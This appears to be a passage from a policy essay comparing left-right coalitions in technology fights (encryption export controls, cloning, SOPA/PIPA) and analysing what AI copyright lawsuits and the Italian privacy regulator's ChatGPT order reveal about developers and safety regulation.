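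By then, the opposition extended well into the political right. The signatories of *An Open Letter to Members of the House Commerce Committee* (1997), from the privacy group EPIC and its allies, included the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the anti-tax group Americans for Tax Reform, and Eagle Forum, a conservative organisation. They admitted that they sometimes disagreed "emphatically with each other". Phyllis Schlafly (1997), president of Eagle Forum, objected in a *Prepared Statement* that computer databases were constantly eroding personal privacy. In the speech *Media Campaign Helps Inform Congressional Action on Encryption*, the Senate's Republican leader, Lott (1998), listed members of Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-led alliance. They included the US Chamber of Commerce, more than 60 technology companies, and the Law Enforcement Alliance of America, a police group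 with funding from the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights organisation.

These allies wanted different things. When the industry-led alliance launched in March 1998, EFF (1998) welcomed it in a joint statement with the ACLU and EPIC, but said the aim was complete repeal of export controls and no domestic limits. Four months later, thirteen companies proposed "private doorbells", a technical method of giving police court-approved access to messages. The open letter had already rejected compromises, including even a "voluntary" key recovery scheme. Its signatories defended the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act, which would have removed most export limits, but objected to the criminal penalties it added for using encryption to further a crime. *Case Study of H.R. 695* (Horiuchi, 1997) records that another left-right coalition had asked for the penalties to be deleted in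 April 1997, comparing them to a special penalty for typing a ransom note.

The SAFE Act eventually had 258 sponsors in the House, well over half its members, but never became law. House committees produced sharply conflicting versions of it in 1997. The administration relaxed the rules itself. It took commercial encryption off the munitions list in late 1996, freed 56-bit products from the key recovery condition in 1998, and removed nearly all the remaining limits on retail products in January 2000.

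In *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin investigated why key escrow ended. They interviewed eleven of the 55 people involved whom they approached, including a former White House official, two former National Security Agency (NSA) officials, industry lobbyists and privacy advocates. Most thought the decisive argument was that foreign customers would refuse American products if the US government could read their messages. The official who had co-chaired the White House encryption committee said that policy papers never presented the court challenges as relevant, but one of the former NSA officials considered the courts the main cause. Stewart Baker, the NSA's former general counsel, thought that privacy groups would probably have lost alone, but that "Silicon Valley plus the privacy community usually wins".

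Jarvis and Martin acknowledge that eleven people's memories of events a quarter of a century earlier are thin evidence. Many of the eleven also had reputations to protect. Still, the sequence of events supports them on one point, that Blaze's discovery cannot explain the end of key escrow. Kehl and colleagues call the discovery the final blow to Clipper, but the government pursued key escrow for another three years.

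The result for privacy was mixed. Strong encryption became standard in online banking, shopping and messaging. But documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described a secret NSA programme to weaken commercial encryption and influence technical standards. Jarvis and Martin think the government may have invested more in covert access because it had lost the public argument. If so, less visible surveillance partly replaced the kind the coalition had defeated, which operated under court orders.

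### A cloning ban that most legislators half wanted

After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, almost nobody in Congress defended cloning a baby. The dispute was over research cloning, in which scientists would create a cloned human embryo and destroy it to obtain stem cells. Religious conservatives opposed this because they regarded the embryo as a human life. Some critics of biotechnology on the left, most of whom supported abortion rights, also opposed it. The activist Jeremy Rifkin feared commercial control over human reproduction, and Judy Norsigian, a women's health advocate, worried about the risks to women who supplied the eggs.

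On 31 July 2001, the House voted 265 to 162 to ban both reproductive and research cloning, after rejecting a substitute that would have allowed the research. In the Senate, Sam Brownback and Mary Landrieu sponsored a similar ban. Dianne Feinstein, Edward Kennedy and two Republicans, Orrin Hatch and Arlen Specter, wanted to outlaw only reproductive cloning, and universities, patients' groups and biotechnology companies supported them. Neither side appeared to have the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster, and in 2002 party leaders could not agree on how to debate the two bills. The House passed its ban again in 2003, but the Senate again did not act.

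Both Senate bills would have banned the cloning of babies, but Congress did not ban it. Most supporters of each bill evidently preferred no law to the other side's law. One side thought a narrower ban would amount to permission to create embryos for destruction, while the other thought a complete ban would deprive patients of cures. United Nations negotiators working on a treaty against reproductive cloning also split over research cloning, and in 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration.

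Without a statute on human cloning, the Food and Drug Administration relied on authority it had claimed in 1998 under laws on drugs and biological products. Anyone who wanted to clone a person would need its permission. The agency could refuse on safety grounds, but those laws gave it no basis for deciding whether cloning was wrong.

### The campaign against SOPA and PIPA

The House's Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) and its Senate counterpart, the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA), would have given prosecutors and copyright holders new powers against websites suspected of piracy. Search engines, payment companies and other intermediaries would have had to help cut those sites off. Hollywood, the recording industry and the US Chamber of Commerce backed the bills, which initially had support from both parties.

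Benkler, Roberts and colleagues (2013), in *Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere*, reconstructed how the opposition grew. They began with articles and blog posts that named the bills, followed the links in them to other relevant pages, and repeated the process until they found nothing new. This gave them 9,757 items from September 2010 to January 2012. They then mapped the links between sites and used the number of incoming links to measure a site's prominence in the debate.

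For more than a year, the debate involved a fairly small group of technology journalists, digital-rights organisations and bloggers. Larger participants, including Reddit, Wikipedia, Google and Mozilla, joined from mid-November 2011. Millions of ordinary people followed in the week of 18 January 2012, when Wikipedia shut its English pages for a day. The technology blog Techdirt received 337 incoming links over the whole period and EFF 315, compared with 78 for the *New York Times*. A single Reddit user started a boycott of the domain registrar Go Daddy, which had supported SOPA. Benkler and colleagues found left-wing and right-wing blogs on the same side throughout, along with Tea Party groups. The early opponents also changed the bills' image from a protection against job-destroying piracy to a form of internet censorship.

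The news organisation ProPublica counted 80 declared supporters of the bills in Congress and 31 declared opponents on 18 January. A day later, it counted 65 supporters and 101 opponents. Most of the new opponents had probably not taken a public position before, since the bills gained 70 opponents but lost only 15 supporters net. This fits Baumgartner and Jones's argument about limited attention better than the common description of Congress changing its mind.

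Who deserves the credit is less clear. Some observers credited Google and Facebook's new power as lobbyists. Benkler and colleagues argue that public debate mattered more, because the arguments and organisations behind the January protest had developed over the preceding 17 months. Their maps of public links show the order in which participants appeared but, as they acknowledge, cannot include private meetings, telephone calls or emails. They also call this a single case "under the most favorable conditions".

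The bills' defeat left the piracy problem unsolved. Copyright owners continued to obtain site-blocking orders in other countries, including the United Kingdom. In January 2025, Representative Zoe Lofgren, a leading opponent of SOPA, introduced a bill to block foreign piracy sites.

### Blocking is easier, with exceptions

| Dispute | Coalition | Legal frame | Outcome | Underlying question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
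| Nuclear power | Residents, environmental groups, some scientists | Environmental review and reactor licensing | Delays and higher costs, but no national ban | Safer reactors, more coal |
| TRIPS | Patent-owning companies, then health groups, generic makers and poorer countries against them | Trade law, with health exceptions | Agreement passed in 1994, softened in 2001 | Cheaper AIDS drugs, patents intact |
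| Encryption | Civil-liberties groups, conservatives, software exporters | Arms-export law | Key escrow dropped, most export limits lifted | Strong encryption, more covert surveillance |
| Cloning | Religious conservatives, left-wing biotechnology critics | New criminal ban | Passed the House, stalled in the Senate | No federal ban on cloning a baby |
| SOPA and PIPA | Technology firms, digital-rights groups, activists on left and right | Copyright enforcement | Both bills abandoned | Piracy continued, search engines stayed open |

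The coalitions that tried to block a proposal did better than those that tried to pass a law. SOPA's opponents shared few positive proposals, but they didn't need any to defeat the bill. Defenders of research cloning needed only enough senators to prevent a vote. The SAFE Act failed even though a majority of the House sponsored it and almost the same alliance had helped defeat Clipper. Benkler and colleagues acknowledge that SOPA's opponents had the advantage of needing to block only one proposal in a system where a bill can be stopped at many points.

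Part of the difference arises because only a few per cent of the bills introduced in Congress become law, so opponents of a randomly chosen bill will nearly always "win", whether or not they form a coalition. SOPA's defeat is more impressive because the bill had powerful sponsors and seemed likely to pass, but a fair comparison would need other well-supported bills that no left-right alliance opposed.

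TRIPS is an exception to the pattern. The corporations behind it won a detailed agreement that bound most of the world's economies. They were rich and wanted similar things, and their government could link patents to trade that other countries depended on. An unlikely coalition would rarely have all of these advantages. Efforts to block a law can also fail. In 2018, Congress passed FOSTA, which made websites more liable for content that facilitates sex trafficking, despite strong opposition from EFF and other digital-rights groups. The Internet Association, a trade group whose members included Google and Facebook, had endorsed an amended version of the Senate's bill several months earlier. The bill's opponents also had a much less favourable public image, since few legislators wanted to appear to be protecting traffickers.

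How hard a coalition's task is depends largely on what happens if nobody acts. Export controls were already in force, so their opponents needed a change, which made them an enacting coalition even though they talked like a blocking one. They got it because the president could rewrite the regulations without Congress. In AI policy, stopping Congress from overriding state laws is easier than establishing a national duty to test frontier models.

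### Rules take the shape of the law people borrow

Environmental law repeatedly limited what nuclear opponents could argue. After Three Mile Island, residents argued that regulators should consider the psychological harm of restarting the plant's undamaged reactor. In 1983, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument because the environmental statute covered effects on the physical environment, not distress over a risk. The same year, the Court upheld a California law that barred new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. Only federal regulators could set rules on radiation safety, so a law openly based on fear of accidents would have been struck down, but the Court accepted California's economic reasons for the ban.

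Arms-export law had equally odd results for encryption, and rules meant to protect national security left Americans' own communications less secure. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked the State Department whether he could export a book on cryptography and a disk containing the source code printed in it. The book needed no licence, but officials classed the disk as a defence article. Companies also had to weaken the encryption in their foreign products, and they left the weak settings in software long after the rules had changed. In 2015, according to Kehl and colleagues, researchers found that attackers could force some modern browsers and websites to use these old "export-grade" keys and then break them.

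Some borrowed laws constrain the result less. In 1994, Congress passed a statute requiring telephone companies to keep their networks open to lawful wiretaps. Privacy advocates disliked the law's main purpose, but they obtained a clause that directly addressed their concern: a carrier need not decrypt a customer's messages unless it supplied the encryption and could undo it. The judges in the nuclear cases could not have added such a clause. But the clause covered only telecommunications carriers, because those were the companies the wiretap law regulated.

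If AI follows this pattern, copyright rulings will mostly produce duties about copying and payment. Rules that reduce severe risks will more often come from laws that mention those risks, as stricter reactor cooling requirements did.

### When allies part

Coalition members tend to reveal their differences when they have to put their demands in writing. In the case of the private doorbells proposal, thirteen companies could accept court-approved access, but the privacy groups could not. Some of the left-wing critics of cloning would have accepted a moratorium on research cloning, while religious conservatives wanted a permanent criminal ban. In the TRIPS dispute, African governments accepted the 2003 waiver on drug exports, but Médecins Sans Frontières and other health groups considered it too complicated to use.

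The corporations behind TRIPS stayed together through years of detailed drafting. Drug companies cared about patents and entertainment companies about copyright, and the agreement could cover each in its own section, so none had to give up much for another. Coalitions are much more likely to split during drafting when their members disagree about the same clause than when they care about different ones.

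The encryption alliance is an exception that is harder to explain, because its members disagreed about the same question, police access, yet stayed on the same side to the end. The most likely reason is that the government never offered the companies a good enough deal. Its 1996 licence offer was temporary and depended on progress with key recovery. If it had offered permanent export rights in return for a modest form of access, many firms might well have accepted, leaving the ACLU and Eagle Forum to continue without them. This supports the bargaining account of defection over the one based on misjudging a threat, since Bidzos and his colleagues understood the threat.

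### Why famous cases can mislead

Scholars study SOPA because its opponents won so dramatically. Few people write case studies of left-right alliances that dissolved after sending a joint letter, so a collection of well-known fights will overstate how often such alliances succeed. The cloning case is an exception because it is famous partly for its deadlock. Participants can also shape the record. Kehl and colleagues worked for an institute that supported strong encryption, and they published their history during a new dispute over encryption, partly to show that the campaigners of the 1990s had been right.

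No one can observe what would have happened without the coalition, either. By 1999, more than 500 foreign companies in nearly 70 countries were making or distributing encryption products, and American controls might have collapsed under that competition alone. Utilities might have stopped ordering reactors in the 1970s even if the Calvert Cliffs lawsuit had failed, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had planned.

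Case studies are better at disproving general claims than at measuring how much an unlikely alliance adds. The SAFE Act shows that a bipartisan majority of sponsors does not guarantee that a technology bill will pass, and TRIPS shows that coalitions can do more than block proposals. To measure an alliance's effect, researchers would need to start with all the bills of a certain type, including the forgotten ones, and compare those that attracted an unlikely alliance with similar ones that did not.

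## Copyright lawsuits and what the court records show

Critics of AI companies have used copyright in court more often than any other borrowed legal frame. The website ChatGPT Is Eating the World keeps count of the American suits. Its *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2025) showed 65 on 5 December 2025, and its *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) showed 138 less than nine months later. Harfield's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (2026) reported eight new ones in that month. Judges have decided the fair use question in only a handful of these cases, so the unusual facts of a few cases have had a great deal of influence.

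### How a training-data suit works

Copyright law regulates copying, so a plaintiff must first identify a copy. The developer of a language model may make several copies of the same book. It makes one when it downloads or scans the book, another if it stores the file for later use, and more when it prepares the text for training. The finished model may contain another copy if it has memorised passages, and a chatbot that repeats those passages makes one more. Many chatbots also fetch web pages while answering questions. A judge can treat each of these copies differently.

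The developer then usually pleads fair use, and the judge weighs the four factors. The purpose of the use tends to favour developers. *AI Trends for 2026* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a developing consensus among judges that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, meaning it puts the work to a substantially new use. The nature of the work helps novelists more than compilers of facts, because copyright protects creative expression more strongly. Developers nearly always copy whole works, which counts against them unless the new purpose requires it.

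Most of the disagreement is about the effect on the market. A model might repeat protected passages and so replace the original. Its developer might have avoided paying for a licence that authors could have sold, although this argument is partly circular, since authors can charge for a use only if the law already requires permission for it. The model might also cause what lawyers call market dilution, by helping people produce so many competing books that the original sells fewer copies, even though none of the new books copies it.

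A single novelist's damages would rarely cover the cost of suing a frontier developer. In a class action, a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, but a judge must first certify the class by finding that the members' claims raise mostly the same questions. Certification can be hard to get in copyright cases because authors and publishers divide their rights in different ways. It also multiplies the possible damages, which gives the defendant a strong reason to settle.

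Before trial, each side must give the other documents and data relevant to the claims, a process called discovery. Plaintiffs' lawyers can question engineers under oath and inspect training data, but court orders usually keep much of what they find confidential.

Plaintiffs who win can choose statutory damages instead of proving their losses. These damages normally range from $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, and are generally available only if the owner registered the copyright in time. Courts can also order the destruction of infringing copies. That power clearly covers a folder of pirated books. Whether it covers a model is much less clear, and may depend on whether the model itself contains copies.

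### The decisions so far

| Case | Ruling | Status |
|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, California | June 2025: training on books was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated books was not | Settled for $1.5 billion, with final approval in July 2026 |
| *Kadrey v. Meta*, California | June 2025: training was fair use on the evidence presented | Trial still to come on other issues in July 2026 |
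| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, federal appeals court in Philadelphia | September 2026: copying legal summaries to train a rival search tool was not fair use | Ruling for Thomson Reuters upheld, damages not yet set |
| *New York Times v. OpenAI*, New York | None yet on fair use | Awaiting a decision in November 2026 |
| *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, London | November 2025: the model was not an infringing copy | Getty obtained permission to appeal |
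| *GEMA v. OpenAI*, Munich | November 2025: the model contained copies of song lyrics | Open to appeal when issued |

In *Bartz*, three authors sued Anthropic over books it had used to train its chatbot, Claude. Judge William Alsup held that training on the books was fair use, and so was buying printed books, cutting off their bindings and scanning them. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites and kept them in a "central library", whether or not it would ever train on them, and Alsup held that this infringed copyright. The authors had not alleged that Claude repeated their books to its users, so he did not decide whether that would infringe.

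Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same federal court ruled for Meta against 13 authors, but he disagreed with Alsup about market dilution. Alsup had dismissed it by comparing training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write, which also produces competitors. Chhabria thought dilution would often defeat a fair use defence, but these authors had presented almost no evidence of it. University of Utah law professor Contreras (2026) sums up the ruling as "usually not fair use, but due to poor lawyering" a win for Meta. Chhabria had not certified a class, so the decision bound only the 13 plaintiffs.

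Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* as the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Three computer science students founded Ross to build a search engine for legal questions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for Ross and drew many of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors write for its Westlaw database. The trial judge found that 2,243 headnotes matched the memos so closely that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. Ross advertised its product as a direct alternative to Westlaw.

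Ross's lawyer told the judges in June 2026 that the lower court's ruling "brings into question the core technology of the AI revolution", according to the Third Circuit (2026) transcript. Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) rejected that framing and called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She also pointed out that Ross's tool was not generative, since it only returned passages from existing judicial opinions.

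The biggest American test, the *New York Times* case against OpenAI and Microsoft, is still to come. The news publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). On 1 September 2026, the US Justice Department, which is not a party to the case, filed a statement of interest giving the court the government's view. The department called training highly transformative and argued that courts should judge it separately from any infringing output a model later produces (Sag, 2026, *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*). Sag is a law professor who has himself filed a brief in the case in favour of fair use. The department also described the success of the American AI industry as a national-security interest (Waldvogel, 2026, *DOJ urges judge to rule for OpenAI, Microsoft in N.Y. Times lawsuit*).

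The government may be less united than the filing suggests. Axios reported that the filing surprised key agencies, and the US Copyright Office had concluded in May 2025 that training is not automatically fair use. The judge, Sidney Stein, does not have to follow the department's opinion.

Two European judgments, a week apart in November 2025, considered whether an AI model itself can infringe copyright. In one, the photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI in London for using its pictures to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped that claim during the trial because it could not show that any training took place in the United Kingdom, but still argued that the model was an infringing copy that Stability AI had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument because the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, did not store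 the pictures. Getty won only a limited trademark claim over images that reproduced its watermark. Mills (2026) points out in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* that the model's provider bears this liability and cannot shift it to users.

In Munich, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, showed that simple prompts made ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs almost exactly. The court concluded that the lyrics were present in the model, that this counted as copying, and that the exception for text and data mining did not cover it. This ruling conflicts less with the Getty ruling than it appears to, because GEMA proved that a model had memorised particular texts and Getty did not. But if weights can contain a copy, a court that can order the destruction of copies may have some power over the model. Getty's dropped claim also shows that a developer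 might avoid that power by training in a country with friendlier law.

### What $1.5 billion meant to Anthropic

Alsup certified a class in July 2025, and the parties settled within six weeks. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91 per cent of them, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The $1.5 billion comes to about $3,110 per book, or roughly $2,900 after legal fees of $101 million (Reuters, *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit*, 2026). An author who splits the money equally with a publisher would get about $1,450.

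In September 2025, Anthropic announced that it had raised $13 billion at a $183 billion valuation and that its annualized revenue had reached more than $5 billion in August. These figures give a sense of the settlement's effect on the company's finances.

| Compared with | Amount | Settlement as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum statutory damages for 482,000 books | $0.36 billion | 415% |
| Maximum statutory damages for 482,000 books | $72 billion | 2% |
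| Annual revenue rate, August 2025 | $5 billion | 30% |
| Funding round, September 2025 | $13 billion | 12% |
| Company valuation, September 2025 | $183 billion | 0.8% |

The settlement was a serious penalty, at thirty per cent of a year's revenue. It did not deter investors, as Anthropic announced the new funding a week after news of the settlement, though before the amount was public. The Final Column's *AI Copyright Litigation Tracker* (2025) lists instalments that run until September 2027, by which time the company expected to be much larger. The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but let it keep its models.

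At $20 each, lawful copies of the 482,000 books would have cost less than $10 million, under 1 per cent of the settlement. Since Alsup had already held that training on purchased books was fair use, the case gave developers a reason to buy their books but hardly any reason to train less. Copyright probably did not slow Anthropic noticeably.

A trial could have changed that, because the maximum award for the books in the settlement was more than five times the new funding round. Reuters put the potential damages even higher, in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In the *New York Times* case, OpenAI and Microsoft would owe about $34 billion if they had to pay Anthropic's rate for all 10.8 million works, and $8 billion even at the statutory minimum. For comparison, OpenAI's March 2025 funding round was for $40 billion. These sums are rough upper estimates, because a judge might count a whole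 issue of a newspaper as one work or exclude many of the articles.

Copyright has exposed the largest developers to a small chance of a ruinous loss more than to a steady cost. That gives them good reason to settle, to buy licences for their most valuable sources and to lobby to change the law. They can do all of this without delaying a model, so copyright is a poor tool for the slowdown PauseAI wanted.

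### Whether licensing favours the largest firms

Ross closed in early 2021, more than five years before it lost its appeal, saying that the lawsuit had left it unable to raise money. It was by far the smallest developer in the six cases and the only one that copyright litigation helped put out of business.

A general duty to buy licences would probably have similar effects. In 2024, the publisher HarperCollins offered authors a three-year AI licence worth $5,000 per book, split equally between author and publisher. At that price, licences for the books in the Anthropic settlement would cost $2.4 billion, which only a few companies could afford. The Justice Department also warned that a win for the *Times* could put smaller publishers at a disadvantage (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Justice Department backs OpenAI in copyright fight with The New York Times*). Smaller publishers may have trouble getting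 a developer's attention.

Some economic theory suggests the opposite. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* summarises a model by the economist Joshua Gans in which licensing works well for small models trained on an identifiable set of works. For large models trained on much of the web, negotiating in advance is infeasible, and Gans prefers to permit training and let harmed authors seek compensation afterwards. On this view, a specialised start-up might cope better with a licensing rule than a frontier developer would.

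Ross suggests a serious limit to that argument, because a small developer can buy a licence only if the owner is willing to sell one. The material Ross used had one identifiable owner, Thomson Reuters, which was also the competitor Ross hoped to replace. Thomson Reuters told the court that it had refused Ross a licence before Ross obtained the material through a contractor, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide*.

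Developers who publish their methods also risk lawsuits, because plaintiffs can use what they publish as evidence. The suit against Meta relied on a research paper in which the company had listed Books3, a collection of pirated books, among the training data for its first Llama model. Meta released the next version eleven days after the authors sued, and it no longer listed its sources. Competition may partly explain this secrecy, but legal risk gave Meta another reason for it.

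Small open developers do have one alternative, which is to train on text that is in the public domain or under open licences. In 2025, the non-profit research group EleutherAI and its partners released a large collection of such text and trained models on it that performed about as well as similarly sized models from Meta's first two generations. Meta's models were already far behind the frontier by then. A strict licensing rule would therefore leave room for small developers but make it harder for them to catch up. The effect on severe risks would be mixed, because governments may find it easier to supervise a few frontier companies, but independent safety researchers would have fewer capable open models to study.

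### The alliances for and against fair use

Authors, book and newspaper publishers, record labels, film studios and photo agencies have all sued AI developers. Many of them belong to the Copyright Alliance, an umbrella group for copyright owners. They agree that developers should ask permission and pay, but they don't all have to be paid in the same way, and several have already made separate deals. The *New York Times* licensed its articles to Amazon in May 2025 while continuing to sue OpenAI. By August 2026, one of the three major record labels had settled with the music generator Suno and two had settled with its rival Udio.

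These deals fit the prediction that groups formed for material benefit leave a coalition early. The *Bartz* authors seem to have wanted payment more than a halt to AI, since owners claimed money for nine in ten books under a settlement that allowed Claude to keep operating. Reuters also found that a minority objected that the amount was too small, while others opted out and are still suing.

The coalition on the other side is more surprising. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI published excerpts from 20 briefs that supported fair use in the *Times* case. Rijo's list of who wrote them includes technology trade groups, the American Library Association, the American Council of the Blind, EFF, the consumer group Public Knowledge, several law professors and a comedian. Rick Santorum, a former Republican senator, filed jointly with Rick Boucher, a former Democratic congressman. OpenAI chose the briefs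 and left out those on the publishers' side.

Yandle's theory fits this group quite well. The venture capital firm Khosla Ventures, an early investor in OpenAI, stands to profit from a ruling for the defendants. Libraries and blind readers supply a public-interest argument, and their stake has little to do with AI. In 2014, a federal appeals court held that fair use protected HathiTrust, a shared digital library that had scanned millions of books to make them searchable and accessible to people with print disabilities. A ruling that narrowed fair use could put such projects at risk.

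Critics find the alliance less principled. Disconnect complained in 2024 that activists who once fought the film and music industries for "the little guy" were now defending some of the biggest companies in the world. But the same groups have taken this position for years. EFF and the American Library Association also filed together in support of Ross in September 2025, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*. By then Ross was a defunct start-up that could offer them nothing. Sabatier's framework would predict this from groups that share beliefs about copyright.

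The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief that supported neither party. It agreed with OpenAI that training was probably fair use, but argued that fetching web pages and reproducing them in a chatbot's answers probably was not. The fair-use side might divide over that distinction. A judge could also adopt it to give each side part of what it wants, leaving developers free to train but requiring them to pay for current news.

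### Whether particular cases make good general rules

Solow-Niederman (2024) argued in *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?* that courts were already regulating AI before most legislatures had acted. When Congress wrote fair use into the Copyright Act in 1976, it deliberately left judges to keep developing the doctrine. A judge who decides whether AI training is fair use therefore has to make law as well as apply it.

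Solow-Niederman doubted that this would produce good rules. A judge sees one dispute at a time and may treat unusual facts as typical. She studied 14 early lawsuits over generative AI and worried that established authors and artists, who come from lucrative sectors, would shape the law for everyone else. Similar suits were also concentrated among a few judges in California and New York. People with less familiar injuries may never get a ruling on the substance of their claims. In a case against GitHub, for instance, the judge dismissed the privacy claims because the plaintiffs had not identified the specific private information at issue.

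Later cases support much of this. Chhabria ruled for Meta because of what one group of lawyers had failed to prove. Because *Bartz* settled, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's decision on training. Anthropic's deputy general counsel told Reuters that the decision "remains the law today", but this is true only in the weak sense that nobody has overturned it, since a trial judge's decision does not bind other judges.

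Judges have been more careful than their readers not to overgeneralise. The appeals court in *Ross* stressed how limited its case was. Within ten days, Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) drew wider lessons for the Copyright Alliance. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance, a group that favours fair use, treated the ruling as damaging to the doctrine as a whole.

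Having several cases at once can correct some errors. Because Alsup and Chhabria ruled within two days of each other and disagreed about market dilution, it was clear that neither view was settled law. Solow-Niederman suggested that more litigation might be needed to offset the harm that litigation does. Copyright owners have since filed many more suits, but these do not bring in the people she thought were missing.

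Courts can compel companies to disclose facts while legislatures do nothing, which is the best reply to her criticism and an advantage she also recognises. Kochetkov (2026), in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, coded 40 laws, court decisions and policy documents, mainly from the European Union and the United States. None of them created a general duty to acknowledge authors whose work a developer had used in training. Scholarly authors usually could not find out whether a developer had used a particular work, because developers held the evidence. The *Bartz* settlement gave book authors some of that information. Its administrators published a searchable list of the 482,000 books, so a novelist could look up a title and learn that Anthropic had downloaded it.

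### Training data came to light, dangerous capabilities did not

The suits have revealed much about how developers obtained text. Alsup's opinion traced Anthropic's downloads to specific pirate libraries and described how the company later bought and scanned printed books. Documents in the Meta case showed that employees worried about downloading pirated books and that the company went ahead after the question reached senior executives. In the *Times* case, the publishers' lawyers inspected OpenAI's training data and obtained an order to preserve ChatGPT logs, which led to a separate dispute over privacy.

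None of the rulings in these cases addressed whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, break into computer systems or evade human control. This is largely because the rules of discovery let a plaintiff demand only material relevant to a claim or defence, and biosecurity test results have no bearing on whether copying a novel was fair. If such results did turn up in a company's files, confidentiality orders would probably keep them from the public.

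The memorisation tests were the closest thing to a safety test. Experts in the Meta case tried to force Llama to repeat the plaintiffs' books and could get no more than about 50 words from any book. Safety testers use a similar approach to draw dangerous instructions out of a model, so the case shows that a court can handle evidence from adversarial testing. But the experts measured copying, and a model that repeats nothing from its training data may still be dangerous.

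The record of Meta's internal decision is somewhat more useful because it shows how a developer responded when its own staff raised a warning. Regulators would want such evidence when deciding whether to trust a company's internal safety process. But this is only one example, and it concerns legal risk. Staff who have seen internal messages read out in court may also be more reluctant to put a safety concern in writing.

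### Little change in safety duties or votes

The American rulings give developers two fairly clear duties. They must acquire books lawfully, and they must not use a competitor's text to build a direct substitute. A frontier developer can meet both duties without testing a model, securing its weights or reporting an incident.

The suits have had more influence on legislative politics, though not obviously in ways that help safety law. Schattschneider's theory implies that the losers in court will try Congress next, and Hawley and Blumenthal proposed their ban on training with copyrighted works within a month of the *Bartz* and *Kadrey* rulings. The timing suggests a connection, but both senators had criticized AI companies for years.

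National security has so far entered the copyright debate mainly as an argument for the developers. The Justice Department told the court that paid licensing would "put U.S. AI companies at a competitive disadvantage" (quoted in Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*). The same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Both events fit the Trump administration's preference for lighter regulation, and there is no sign that the copyright dispute took time or votes away from the safety bills.

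A victory for the *Times* could affect safety bills more than any court decision so far. Developers facing billions of dollars in damages would need Congress to pass a law, and legislators could ask for concessions such as safety testing in return. But publishers and record labels would be in the same negotiations, asking for licence fees.

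## Privacy law and what regulators' decisions show

Data-protection authorities can act much faster than courts. In March 2023, Italy's authority, the Garante, restricted ChatGPT ten days after a software bug exposed some users' details. By contrast, the *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 and was still waiting for a ruling on fair use almost three years later.

Data protection authorities were often the first regulators to act on AI because they needed no new law. The GDPR applies whenever an organisation processes personal data, which includes collecting it, storing it and training a model on it. Language models learn from text that contains a lot of information about real people, so the authorities could act on ChatGPT from the day it launched. An authority can open a case on its own initiative, demand answers and stop the processing while it investigates. It can do this without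 first showing that anyone suffered harm, whereas a novelist suing for copyright infringement has to find a copied book and persuade a judge.

OpenAI's lack of a European office also made it easier for regulators to act. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company that operates across the EU normally answers to one lead authority, in the country of its main establishment. OpenAI had none in March 2023, so each national authority could act alone.

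### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) records that names, email addresses and the last four digits of subscribers' payment cards might also have been visible. The Garante opened an investigation after seeing press reports and soon extended it well beyond the bug.

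The Italian regulator's urgent order of 30 March had four main grounds. OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data, and it had no legal basis for training on that data. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, although the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. OpenAI said the service was for people over 13 but did nothing to check users' ages. The English announcement, reprinted in CR-online's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA*, described the order as an "immediate temporary limitation" on processing Italian users' data. That amounted to a ban, because a chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type. OpenAI had 20 days to explain how it would comply or risk a fine, according to WilmerHale's *Italy's Privacy Regulator Takes Action Against ChatGPT* (2023). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company had stopped offering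 ChatGPT in Italy, though he thought it was following all privacy laws.

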